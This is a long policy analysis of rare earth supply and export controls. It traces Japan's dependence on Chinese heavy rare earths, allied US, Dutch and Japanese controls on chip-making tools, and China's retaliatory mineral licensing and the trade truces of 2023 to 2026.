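Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw materials in the first half of 2026, down 82% from a year earlier, and 204 tonnes of yttrium, down 74%. These Japanese customs figures appear in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). The Chinese state-owned newspaper used them to argue that Japan cannot manage without China. The figures show no dysprosium from China in January, February, May or June, which implies that some arrived in March and April. The Chinese data record no exports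 at all, perhaps because the two countries classify some materials differently.

Lynas could not fill the gap. The import figures imply that Japan bought about 72 tonnes of dysprosium in the first half of 2025. Even if Lynas had supplied all 13 tonnes in 2026, it would have replaced only 18% of that. Japan uses hundreds of tonnes of dysprosium a year, according to CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls. JOGMEC's other large refining investment, a project in France, dates only from 2025.

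China's April 2025 export controls on seven rare earths did not cover neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr), Lynas's main product, so Japan's best alternative supply was of a material that China had not cut off. Lynas would matter much more if China restricted neodymium as well. It is hard to tell from trade data how much Lynas NdPr already reaches Japan. Japan's rare earth imports from Malaysia, where Lynas separates its ore, were only slightly over one tonne of metal content in January 2026, according to *Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports*. Some Lynas material probably arrives from Vietnam, which shipped about 221 tonnes that month.

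By October, the most urgent shortage was of yttrium, which manufacturers need for cars, aircraft engines and chips. Japan's stocks would last only a few months, and a kilogram cost $9 in China but $1,150 to $1,175 elsewhere, according to Naumova (2026), who summarised a Financial Times report for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A price more than 120 times as high should attract new producers, as high prices did after 2010, but a new separation plant takes years to build.

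In 2012 Seaman judged that another cut-off would harm China more than Japan. He was looking at a year when Japan's total imports had collapsed and China's share had fallen to 49%. Those totals did not show Japan's dependence on heavy rare earths, which turned out to matter most. Japan's 15 years of effort protected it best in light rare earths.

China's foreign ministry said the export controls were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and its acquisition of nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). WTO rules contain an exception for national security, so the 2014 ruling against China's quotas is less useful to Japan against these controls.

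Japan has put more effort into recycling and joined a G7 pledge to rely less on single suppliers of rare earths by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). For nearer-term relief, Japanese officials asked the United States to persuade Beijing to ease its export controls, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). China publicly defended the controls on 21 October.

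## US, Dutch and Japanese controls on chip-making tools

Although Japan depends on China for heavy rare earths, China depends on Japan, the Netherlands and the United States for the machines that make advanced chips. Since 2022 the three governments have restricted sales of these machines to China to slow its production of the processors needed for AI and modern weapons. They have no treaty and no committee like CoCom. Each keeps its own list of controlled machines, and Chinese buyers have taken advantage of the differences between the lists.

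### Why three countries can restrict advanced chips

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography scanner projects a pattern onto the coating, and a developing machine washes away the parts the light has changed. An etching machine then removes the film wherever the coating is gone. Inspection machines check for defects and measure whether the layer lines up with the one beneath it before the fab starts the next one.

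| Step | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Depositing films | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), with Nikon and Canon (Japan) in older types |
| Etching | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US) |

Companies from the three countries earned more than 95% of the ten largest toolmakers' revenue in late 2025, but at most steps of chipmaking no single country can keep a fab from getting tools. If the US bars Lam Research from selling a fab an etching machine, the fab can ask Japan's Tokyo Electron. The exception is lithography, where the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners. ASML also ships 90% of immersion scanners, the next best kind, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026),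 a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls.

EUV scanners print with 13.5-nanometre light. Immersion scanners use 193-nanometre light, which they sharpen by passing it through a layer of water, but they cannot print the finest lines in a single pass. A fab can still print those lines by multi-patterning, which means splitting a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and printing them one after another. This takes more machine time, and each extra pass can be slightly misaligned and ruin chips.

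The United States also claims authority over some foreign machines through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The rule can cover ASML's scanners because Cymer, a California company that ASML owns, makes their light sources.

### From one country's rules to three

The Dutch government has kept EUV scanners out of China since 2019. American controls at that time mostly applied to individual companies. The Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019 and SMIC, China's largest foundry, in 2020. An American supplier needs a licence to sell to a listed company and usually doesn't get one.

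In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of the tools for making them, to China as a whole. It also required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production there. Washington acted without its partners and then had to persuade them. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed informally to restrict tools above certain performance thresholds, but they have never published the terms.

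Japan began to require licences for 23 types of tool in July 2023, and its rules did not mention China. The Dutch government followed in September with a licence requirement for ASML's newer immersion scanners. The next month the United States tightened its own rules, which then covered an older ASML model, the NXT:1980Di, that was not on the Dutch list. The Netherlands did not add such models to its list until September 2024, almost two years after the first American rules. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to more tools, some of the software that adapts scanners for multi-patterning, and high-bandwidth memory.

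The three countries' controls still differ. The United States forbids Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to service machines in restricted Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are allowed to, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. This matters because immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's engineers often do it on site. US rules also bar American companies from sending spare parts to advanced fabs. The American Enterprise Institute wants the allies to control vital components too, because a buyer could import a restricted machine in pieces, although assembling a scanner that way would be slow and hard.

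The widest gap in the controls is older tools, because the rules depend partly on who the buyer is and what it intends to make. A Chinese fab that is not on a restricted list can order an immersion scanner to make older chips for cars and appliances, then later use it for multi-patterning to make more advanced ones.

### The four-party chip grouping

In March 2022, before any of these rules, the United States proposed a chip grouping with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which newspapers called Chip 4 or Fab 4. Officials held a preliminary meeting that September and a video conference in February 2023, where they discussed how to keep chips flowing in a crisis. The talks produced no joint controls, fund or secretariat.

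South Korea was the most reluctant to join. China and Hong Kong bought about 60% of its chip exports, Samsung and SK Hynix ran large memory plants in Xi'an and Wuxi, and Beijing urged Seoul to stay out. Seoul could also get what it most needed, continued access to American tools for the Korean plants in China, directly from Washington. The October 2022 rules threatened to cut off that access, so the United States gave both companies a one-year exemption and later extended it.

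The grouping's proposed membership was also poorly suited to denying the excluded country chip-making tools. Taiwan and South Korea make chips but few of the machines used to produce them, and the Netherlands, whose scanners matter most, was not invited. Once the United States had an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan, it no longer needed the grouping to restrict tools.

### Chinese purchases rose

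Chinese fabs bought more non-American tools after the American controls began. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission working paper, uses monthly data on exports from seven chip-producing economies between January 2017 and August 2024. It compares exports to China of the goods that American controls covered with exports of other goods and exports to other destinations. American chip exports to China fell by 21%, while tool exports to China from the other economies rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year above the earlier average. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan.

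The direction of the change is more certain than its size, since a second statistical method gave an increase of only 23%. Exports began to rise about eight months after the controls and rose more after the second round of tool rules in late 2023 than after the first. This timing suggests stockpiling, and Bonnet and colleagues think Chinese companies were buying ahead of Western restrictions they expected. But the customs categories do not separate advanced tools from ordinary ones, and China was also building many fabs for older chips, so some of these purchases would have happened anyway.

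The trade data only partly support the complaint by American sponsors of tighter controls that allied toolmakers took business American companies had to give up. The study found no significant fall in American tool exports to China. Singapore's tool exports to China also rose, and Applied Materials has large factories there, so some of the gain outside the United States probably went to an American company. Taiwan was the only economy whose exports of both chips and tools to China fell. Its chip industry relies heavily on American technology, so American rules bind it even without a supply grouping.

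ASML's sales show the same rush. The figures below come from Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026).

| Period | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 8% |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 46% |
| All of 2023 | 29% |
| 2024 | 36% |
| 2025 | 33% |
| 2026 (ASML's forecast) | About 20% |

Figures for China's share of ASML's sales are approximate because some count only machines and others include servicing. Tom's Hardware puts the 2024 share at 41% of machine sales. In October 2026, ASML still expected about 20% for the year, according to an article in the state-owned Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

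The controls explain only part of the 2026 drop in China's share of ASML's sales. ASML had been working through a backlog of Chinese orders, and the AI boom raised its sales to everyone else, which shrinks China's share even if Chinese orders hold steady. At the start of 2026, ASML forecast total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion, so a 20% share would be worth €7 billion to €8 billion, compared with the roughly €10 billion of goods and services it sold to China in 2024. Sales to China would still fall, but by much less than the drop in share from 36% to 20% suggests.

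Some tools may also have reached China through Southeast Asia. Bonnet and colleagues found that tool exports to the region from countries other than the United States rose about half as strongly as exports to China. But Singapore and Malaysia have growing chip industries of their own, and the study did not trace individual shipments.

### What Chinese fabs can make

SMIC was making and selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV scanners. The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of chip technology, and a smaller number means a newer generation. TSMC had reached 7 nanometres in 2018.

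Multi-patterning made these chips expensive. Analysts estimated that fewer than half of the processors SMIC made for a Huawei phone worked, against about 90% at leading foundries, according to Cornell Policy Review's *Chips and Consequences*. SMIC's 5-nanometre process may have a yield, or share of working chips, as low as 20%, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that this process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's. If a wafer costs SMIC 45% more to process, and 20% of its chips work against 90% of TSMC's, each working SMIC chip costs about six and a half times as much. The real multiple is probably lower, because even TSMC's yield on very large AI chips is below 90%.

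China can tolerate this inefficiency up to a point. The Soviet Union could mine extremely poor uranium ore because a bomb programme needs only a modest tonnage of uranium. But AI companies need processors by the million, so a low yield limits what they can do even when the state covers the losses.

The institute estimates that China produces only 1% to 2% as much computing capacity as the American-led chip industry. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI processors in 2025, but most contained silicon that TSMC had made before American sanctions cut off the supply. Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into its processors. Its newer processors use two dies each, so this may be only enough to match the 2025 total with Chinese silicon.

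The institute wants to stop sales of immersion scanners, but by its own figures Huawei does not seem to be short of them. It estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 in 2024, and that each can make at most 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. If a wafer needs 100 passes and holds 80 large AI dies, of which 20% work, Huawei's 1.6 million dies would need 100,000 wafers and 10 million passes, or a year's work for about four scanners running at their maximum. Real scanners run below their maximum and also print other chips, but Chinese companies bought about twenty times that number in 2024. Yield, memory and packaging are therefore more likely than scanners to limit Huawei in the next few years.

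A ban on new scanners would take a long time to have much effect, while a ban on servicing could hurt sooner because it would affect machines that China already has. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that experts expect China to struggle to keep its lithography equipment running without foreign servicing.

China is weaker in high-bandwidth memory than in processors. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that Chinese memory makers were producing HBM2, which dates from 2016, and planned to ship HBM3 in 2026. South Korean and American companies still dominate the market.

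Chinese toolmakers are growing from a small base. China buys about 30% of the world's chip-making tools. Only one Chinese company is among the ten largest toolmakers, and it earns 4.4% of their combined revenue. If it sells almost entirely at home, it supplies somewhat more than a tenth of what Chinese fabs buy, and smaller Chinese toolmakers add to that. Chinese toolmakers are weakest in lithography, where SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion scanner. The scanner was designed for 28-nanometre chips, but SMIC hopes to use it for 7-nanometre chips through multi-patterning.

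Estimates of how many restricted AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 range from about ten thousand to several hundred thousand. Chinese companies can also legally rent such chips in foreign data centres. Both routes weaken the ban on selling chips to China, but neither helps Chinese fabs make them.

### The gap in AI models

Officials often judge the controls by how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) came from China and was about three months behind the best closed models. That lag is short after four years of controls, but it is a very indirect measure of the tool controls' effect.

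Chinese developers have trained important models on American chips rather than Chinese ones. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the American limits of the time. DeepSeek also found ways to train with less computing power. Its success is therefore better evidence of loopholes in the chip rules and the skill of its engineers than of the abilities of Chinese fabs.

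A chip shortage may also limit how many people a company can serve more than it limits the quality of its best model. The American Enterprise Institute argues that Chinese companies lack the computing power to offer their models worldwide at scale.

### What the controls cost American suppliers

The most detailed evidence on cost covers American companies. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) collected the dates on which the Commerce Department added Chinese organisations to its control lists, and used a database of business relationships to find those organisations' American suppliers. They compared these suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, but not to listed customers.

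The suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% relative to the level predicted from the wider market. This cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and the 156 suppliers about $130 billion in total. Their revenue fell 8.6%, their workforce 6.6%, and their operating profit by a quarter of its usual level. They did not significantly cut investment in plant and equipment. They found no replacement customers at home or in allied countries in the next three years. They also dropped some Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would resell the goods or be listed next.

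A few very large companies account for much of the $130 billion, since a 2.5% loss worth $857 million implies an average company value of about $34 billion. The listings date from 2010 to 2022, so they mostly predate the October 2022 tool rules. The figure also measures how much profit investors expected the companies to lose, and they may have been wrong.

The harm can spread beyond the controlled goods. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, examined the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected American companies also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

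*Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?*, from the think tank CSIS, replies to Macchiavelli, one of Crosignani's co-authors. It accepts that the controls cost American companies sales and profit, but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, the greater danger is that other countries' companies replace them in China and help it catch up. Crosignani and colleagues' results give this argument some support, because foreign suppliers to the listed Chinese companies increased their revenue, and the increase was larger among suppliers from countries allied with the United States. This finding can support either fewer American controls or stricter allied ones.

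ASML has so far suffered little visible harm. In 2025 it sold 279 older, non-EUV lithography machines, down from 374 the year before, but total sales rose by 15.6%, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. Demand for EUV scanners from makers of AI chips more than made up for the drop. If that demand weakened, the controls would become much harder for the Netherlands to bear.

### The fight over burden-sharing

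In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to force the allies to adopt American standards. Its main targets are ASML, Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The original version gave American agencies 60 days to identify the most important machines and fabs, and the Commerce Department 150 days to negotiate matching controls. If the talks failed, the department would apply the foreign direct product rule to any foreign tool that contained American software, technology or components. Tom's Hardware notes that this would cover virtually every advanced tool in the world.

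The bill would also restrict servicing. According to the Office of Sen. Pete Ricketts (2026), one of its sponsors, the bill puts diplomacy first and lets the president's officials take more time on national security grounds. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom Senate Democrats quote in support of the bill, called it prudent to work with allies before using extraterritorial controls.

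The Dutch government sees the bill as an attempt to apply American law in the Netherlands. West Europeans made the same complaint about American re-export rules under CoCom. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times article that relays Bloomberg and Reuters reports.

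The bill still gained support. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a package of chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released an annual defence bill that included a softer version of the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said this version would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The defence bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require companies to track their chips. Congress had not yet voted on it.

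American pressure could close the gap in servicing, but it could also give European toolmakers a reason to remove American parts from their machines. China's main form of retaliation, controls on mineral exports, also hurts countries that had no say in the American rules.

### Did the controls buy time or create rivals?

The case that the controls bought time rests mostly on EUV scanners. SMIC had ordered one before the Dutch government blocked delivery, so without the block China would almost certainly have had the technology years ago. SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation about four years after TSMC. TSMC began producing 5-nanometre chips in volume in 2020, and according to the American Enterprise Institute, SMIC was still developing its version in the spring of 2026. The gap has grown from four years to nearly six or more, as one would expect if the lack of EUV scanners was starting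 to slow SMIC down. This is only rough evidence, because SMIC might also have fallen behind without any controls, as several Western chipmakers did.

The argument that the controls created rivals is based on Chinese buyers switching to local suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers barely changed. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. A fab that can buy the best foreign machine has no reason to risk its production on an unproven Chinese one. Once it fears losing access to the foreign machine, it will work with a local supplier and help that supplier improve.

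But China had chosen self-reliance long before 2022. The Made in China 2025 plan aimed for Chinese-made chips to supply 70% of the home market by 2025, and by 2019 a state fund had put about $20 billion into the industry and begun on another $28 billion. Bonnet and colleagues attribute much of the growth in Chinese chip production in 2023 to plants funded by those investments. The controls probably had more effect on how fast Chinese toolmakers won customers than on whether Beijing supported them.

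Both effects can be real because they work on different timescales. Chinese fabs lost access to EUV immediately, while a domestic replacement may take many years. Chinese companies are closer to making older tools themselves. The three countries made the trade-off worse than necessary by aligning their controls slowly. China had warning from the American rules in October 2022 and could then buy Dutch immersion scanners with few limits until September 2024. A servicing ban would partly make up for that delay, but its effect would weaken as Chinese engineers learned to maintain the machines without ASML.

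## China's mineral export controls, 2023–2026

While the United States, the Netherlands and Japan were restricting chip-making tools, China began to require export licences for metals that their factories and armed forces buy from it. According to *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon* (Teer, 2026), Beijing put controls on gallium, rare earths and at least seven other materials between 2023 and 2026. In spring 2025 the controls stopped car production lines on three continents. That autumn they helped Beijing win a delay to a new American export rule.

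### Four rounds of controls

Each of the four main rounds followed a Western measure.

| Western step | Chinese measure | What it did | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands announces licences for immersion scanners | 3 July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, for all destinations | In force |
| 2 December 2024: the United States restricts more tools and high-bandwidth memory | 3 December 2024 | Near-total ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, closer checks on graphite, and a ban on dual-use sales to the US military | Mineral ban and graphite checks paused until 27 January 2027, military ban in force |
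| 2 April 2025: President Trump announces tariffs on most countries | 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and some magnets, for all destinations | In force |
| 29 September 2025: the United States extends its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones | 9 October 2025 | Licences for some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or technology | Paused until 10 January 2027 |

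Between these rounds, China also introduced export licences for graphite in 2023 and antimony in 2024. It added tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium in February 2025, on the day a new American tariff took effect.

China announced three of the four main rounds of controls each within three days of a Western measure. Officials could hardly have drafted the April 2025 list, with its dozens of customs codes, in two days. They had probably prepared the controls in advance and waited for an occasion to use them. *China Hits Back*, by the Chinese metals-data company SMM, describes a later measure, from June 2026, as a long-planned response.

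Only the first round of controls responded to restrictions that several allies had coordinated. The second and fourth followed American chip rules, and the third followed American tariffs that also applied to US allies. Yet the third round's licensing requirements, introduced in April 2025, apply to buyers everywhere, so Japanese and European companies had to deal with controls that their governments had not provoked.

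### How a licence works

Chinese exporters must apply to the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) for permission to ship a controlled item. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), which names no country, covers samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, as metals, alloys, oxides or other compounds. It also covers magnets that contain samarium, terbium or dysprosium.

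Exporters must declare the end user before shipping, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*, so the ministry learns how much of each material a foreign factory needs. It can approve one buyer, refuse another and delay a third without changing any published rule. Chinese law gives it 45 working days to decide, so a company that applied in the first week of April 2025 could wait until about mid-June.

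A neodymium magnet without dysprosium or terbium needs no export licence. But customs officers who doubt an exporter's declaration hold the goods while they question it. This is a likely reason China's exports of all magnets, controlled or not, collapsed that spring.

After a trade truce in late 2025, China also began to issue general licences, which last a year and set a volume for each customer. Evenett reports that these licences favour established producers and their regular clients, while small producers still have to apply in the usual way. EU officials said China had approved about half of applications in October 2025 and about 75% by December.

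The ministry can also ban exports to specific companies by name. In June 2026 it banned dual-use exports to ten American organisations, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the companies at the centre of US plans for a domestic magnet industry. It said it was responding to a "malicious practice" by the US government, which had just added Alibaba, BYD and others to a list of companies it links to China's military. Analysts thought the ban largely symbolic because most of the ten did little business in China, according to Profit's *China adds US rare earth firms to export control list* (2026), a Reuters report. In July China imposed the same ban on 14 European organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall and the Czech truck maker Tatra, as S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026) reports. It had already barred dozens of Japanese organisations.

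Licensing delays can do more damage than a named ban. A US official told Reuters that one large American company with defence and civilian businesses was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it could not get a licence. The White House had to intervene with Beijing to get the approvals, according to Profit's *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026).

### Rules for goods made abroad

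The October 2025 rules would have extended Chinese licensing to companies outside China. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required a foreign company to get a Chinese permit before exporting certain magnets, parts that contain them, and sputtering targets, the discs of material from which chipmakers deposit thin films. It applied in three cases:

- The item contained listed Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1% of its value.
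- A foreign factory had made it from Chinese rare earths with Chinese refining, magnet-making or recycling technology.
- The item itself came from China.

A $500 electric motor would need a permit if it contained 50 cents' worth of the listed elements. At S&P Global's June 2026 North American price for dysprosium oxide, $2,100 a kilogram, 50 cents buys about a quarter of a gram. More goods would need permits as Chinese controls raised the price of dysprosium, because the same quantity would make up a larger share of a product's value.

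The ministry would normally refuse permits for foreign military users and for companies on China's control lists and their majority-owned subsidiaries. It would decide case by case on permits for items used to make logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, for advanced memory chips, and for AI research with potential military uses. The United States had applied the same methods to China. Its foreign direct product rule reaches goods made abroad, and ten days earlier it had extended its own control list to subsidiaries.

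Other announcements that day restricted exports of rare earth technology, five more rare earths, and some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. The technology restrictions could have slowed other countries' efforts to build refineries and magnet plants, because the most experienced engineers are Chinese. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* describes them as an embargo on skilled workers and know-how. Most of the rules for foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended them before then.

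### The shortages of 2025

The April 2025 licensing requirements affected magnet buyers almost at once. The figures below come from Chinese customs data, as reported by S&P Global, the Washington research institute ICAS (2025), and Evenett.

| Period | Magnet exports to the world (tonnes) | Magnet exports to the United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,239 | 46 |
| June 2025 | About 3,200 | About 350 |
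| July 2025 | 4,958 | 0.2% below the 2024 monthly average |
| November 2025 to April 2026, monthly average | About 5,530 | 510 |

The May figure was 73.4% lower than a year earlier, according to S&P Global. By July, total exports were 5.8% higher than in July 2024.

Some manufacturers held only about a week's stock of magnets. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May, Suzuki suspended production of one model in Japan, and carmakers in India cut output. European parts makers shut some production lines, and their trade association said in early June that China had approved only about a quarter of the industry's several hundred applications. These stoppages were short and affected a small share of world car production, but some companies were within days of more serious disruption.

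Prices rose much more outside China than inside it. Between April 2025 and May 2026, dysprosium and terbium prices outside China rose four- to five-fold and yttrium prices about 140-fold, according to data from the consultancy Argus cited by Reuters. Chinese factories need no export licence, and material that cannot be exported adds to their supply. By October 2026, yttrium cost more than 120 times as much abroad as in China.

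This price gap gives Chinese magnet makers a cost advantage. A kilogram of magnet with 3% dysprosium takes about 34 grams of dysprosium oxide, which cost about $72 at the June 2026 North American price. At a quarter of that price, it would cost $18. Neha Mukherjee of Benchmark Mineral Intelligence told Reuters that manufacturers were paying 1.5 to 3 times as much for magnets as before the controls.

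### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple components such as diodes and transistors, which cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. It makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends about 70% of its chips to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging, one of the few steps in the chip supply chain where China is strong.

The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. A US rule issued on 29 September 2025 extended the restrictions to Wingtech's subsidiaries, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block Nexperia's major decisions. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The Dutch government said it feared that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe. Court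 papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to be exempt from the restrictions.

On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting. By the end of the month Honda had stopped work at a Mexican plant and cut output in the United States and Canada, and European carmakers were warning of stoppages. Switching suppliers would have cost little, but carmakers test and approve each component before using it, which can take months.

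The United States and China settled much of the problem without the Dutch. After their leaders met at the end of October, China allowed exports of Nexperia chips for civilian use. The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year, six weeks after the Netherlands had acted partly to protect Nexperia from it. Karremans suspended the Dutch order on 19 November. Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations were still in dispute, and the Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

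The Nexperia dispute was about company ownership as well as export controls, so China might have retaliated even without the American rule. But it showed an ally's government how quickly Washington could trade away a restriction that the ally had already made sacrifices to accommodate.

### Supply through third countries

China's December 2024 ban targeted American buyers, and other countries could still get the same minerals with a licence. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony and each has only one smelter, but both had become leading buyers of Chinese antimony. One Thai company involved in the trade belonged to a Chinese antimony producer.

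The same report found that American imports of gallium, germanium and antimony were on course to match or exceed pre-ban levels, although at higher prices. Trade data alone cannot prove that a particular shipment came from China, but two countries with so little production of their own could hardly have supplied that much antimony without transshipment.

Under the ban, anyone in any country was liable for passing Chinese minerals to American buyers. In May 2025 Beijing also began a campaign against smuggling. Transshipment continued because traders in places like Bangkok had little to fear from Chinese courts and could earn a large premium.

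The April 2025 licences are harder to evade through third countries. They cover every destination, so a Thai intermediary also needs approval and has to name an end user. Some buyers can avoid them legally by importing finished goods. The Center on Global Energy Policy reports that the United States imported 451,575 electric cars in 2025, mostly from countries that buy Chinese magnets, and that each motor needs 1 to 2 kilograms of magnets. Assuming one motor per car, these imports contained roughly 450 to 900 tonnes of magnets, or about three and a half to seven weeks of normal direct shipments. Importing finished goods does not help an American company that makes motors.

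### The truces and the American concessions

The two governments agreed to a 90-day truce in May 2025, but American officials complained that China was slow to issue licences. A second deal followed in June. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* predicted it would be temporary, and four months later China announced the rules for foreign-made goods.

The United States made its first concessions on chips with this June deal, withdrawing restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed only weeks earlier. In July it also let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a processor designed to meet earlier American limits. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to the rare earth talks.

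Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China would suspend the October rules and issue general licences, and the United States would postpone its subsidiaries rule, which would have added thousands of Chinese companies to its blacklist, according to Evenett. The deal also covered tariffs, port fees, farm purchases and TikTok's US ownership. The Wire China (2025) wrote that the rare earth restrictions had forced Washington to delay the rule. The timing supports this view, since the rule had been in force for only a month.

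The American controls on chip-making tools stayed in place, but in December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger processor than the H20. The Busan terms did not include the H200, and Nvidia had lobbied hard to sell it, so China's mineral controls were at most one reason for the decision.

The United States and China described the Busan deal differently. The White House said that general licences meant "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". About a week later, MOFCOM suspended only the December 2024 ban on selling gallium and other minerals to the United States, and did not mention the 2023 licensing requirements. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* sets out this difference and reports growing evidence that American gallium buyers had seen no relief.

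The April 2025 licences also remained. In October 2025 Washington said China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a White House summary said only that China would address American concerns about shortages. Benchmark's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* takes the change in wording as a sign that Washington had implicitly accepted the licensing system. A September summit in Washington made no progress on the restrictions, according to Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*. On 7 November 2026, *US urges China to meet rare earths commitments ahead of Trump-Xi meetings* (Acharya and Lawder, 2026) reported that two senior American officials were still pressing China to carry out the Busan terms.

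China then extended its pauses for two months at a time. On 9 November it extended the pause on the October 2025 rules to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it extended the pause on the mineral ban to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on sales to the US military stayed in force. China granted the second extension despite new American controls on AI technology, which had led South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers to stop some shipments to China, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). The shorter extensions mean the controls could resume within months while the two governments negotiate a longer deal.

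### Who has received supplies since Busan

Evenett compared China's exports from November 2025 to April 2026 with the same six months in the four previous years. Among major destinations, only magnet shipments to the United States fell below the range of those years.

| Destination | Magnet exports compared with the four-year average |
|---|---|
| Japan | +50% |
| European Union | +36% |
| South Korea | +29% |
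| Southeast Asia (ASEAN) | +22% |
| United Kingdom | −4% |
| United States | −9% |
| World | +25% |

Evenett suggests that the pattern may be delayed punishment for the trade war. But a 9% shortfall is small, and American tariffs on Chinese goods may also have reduced orders. Later data show a larger shortfall. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) reports that shipments in 2026, up to July, were 20% below the 2022–2024 average. August shipments were 512 tonnes, down 13% from a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026).

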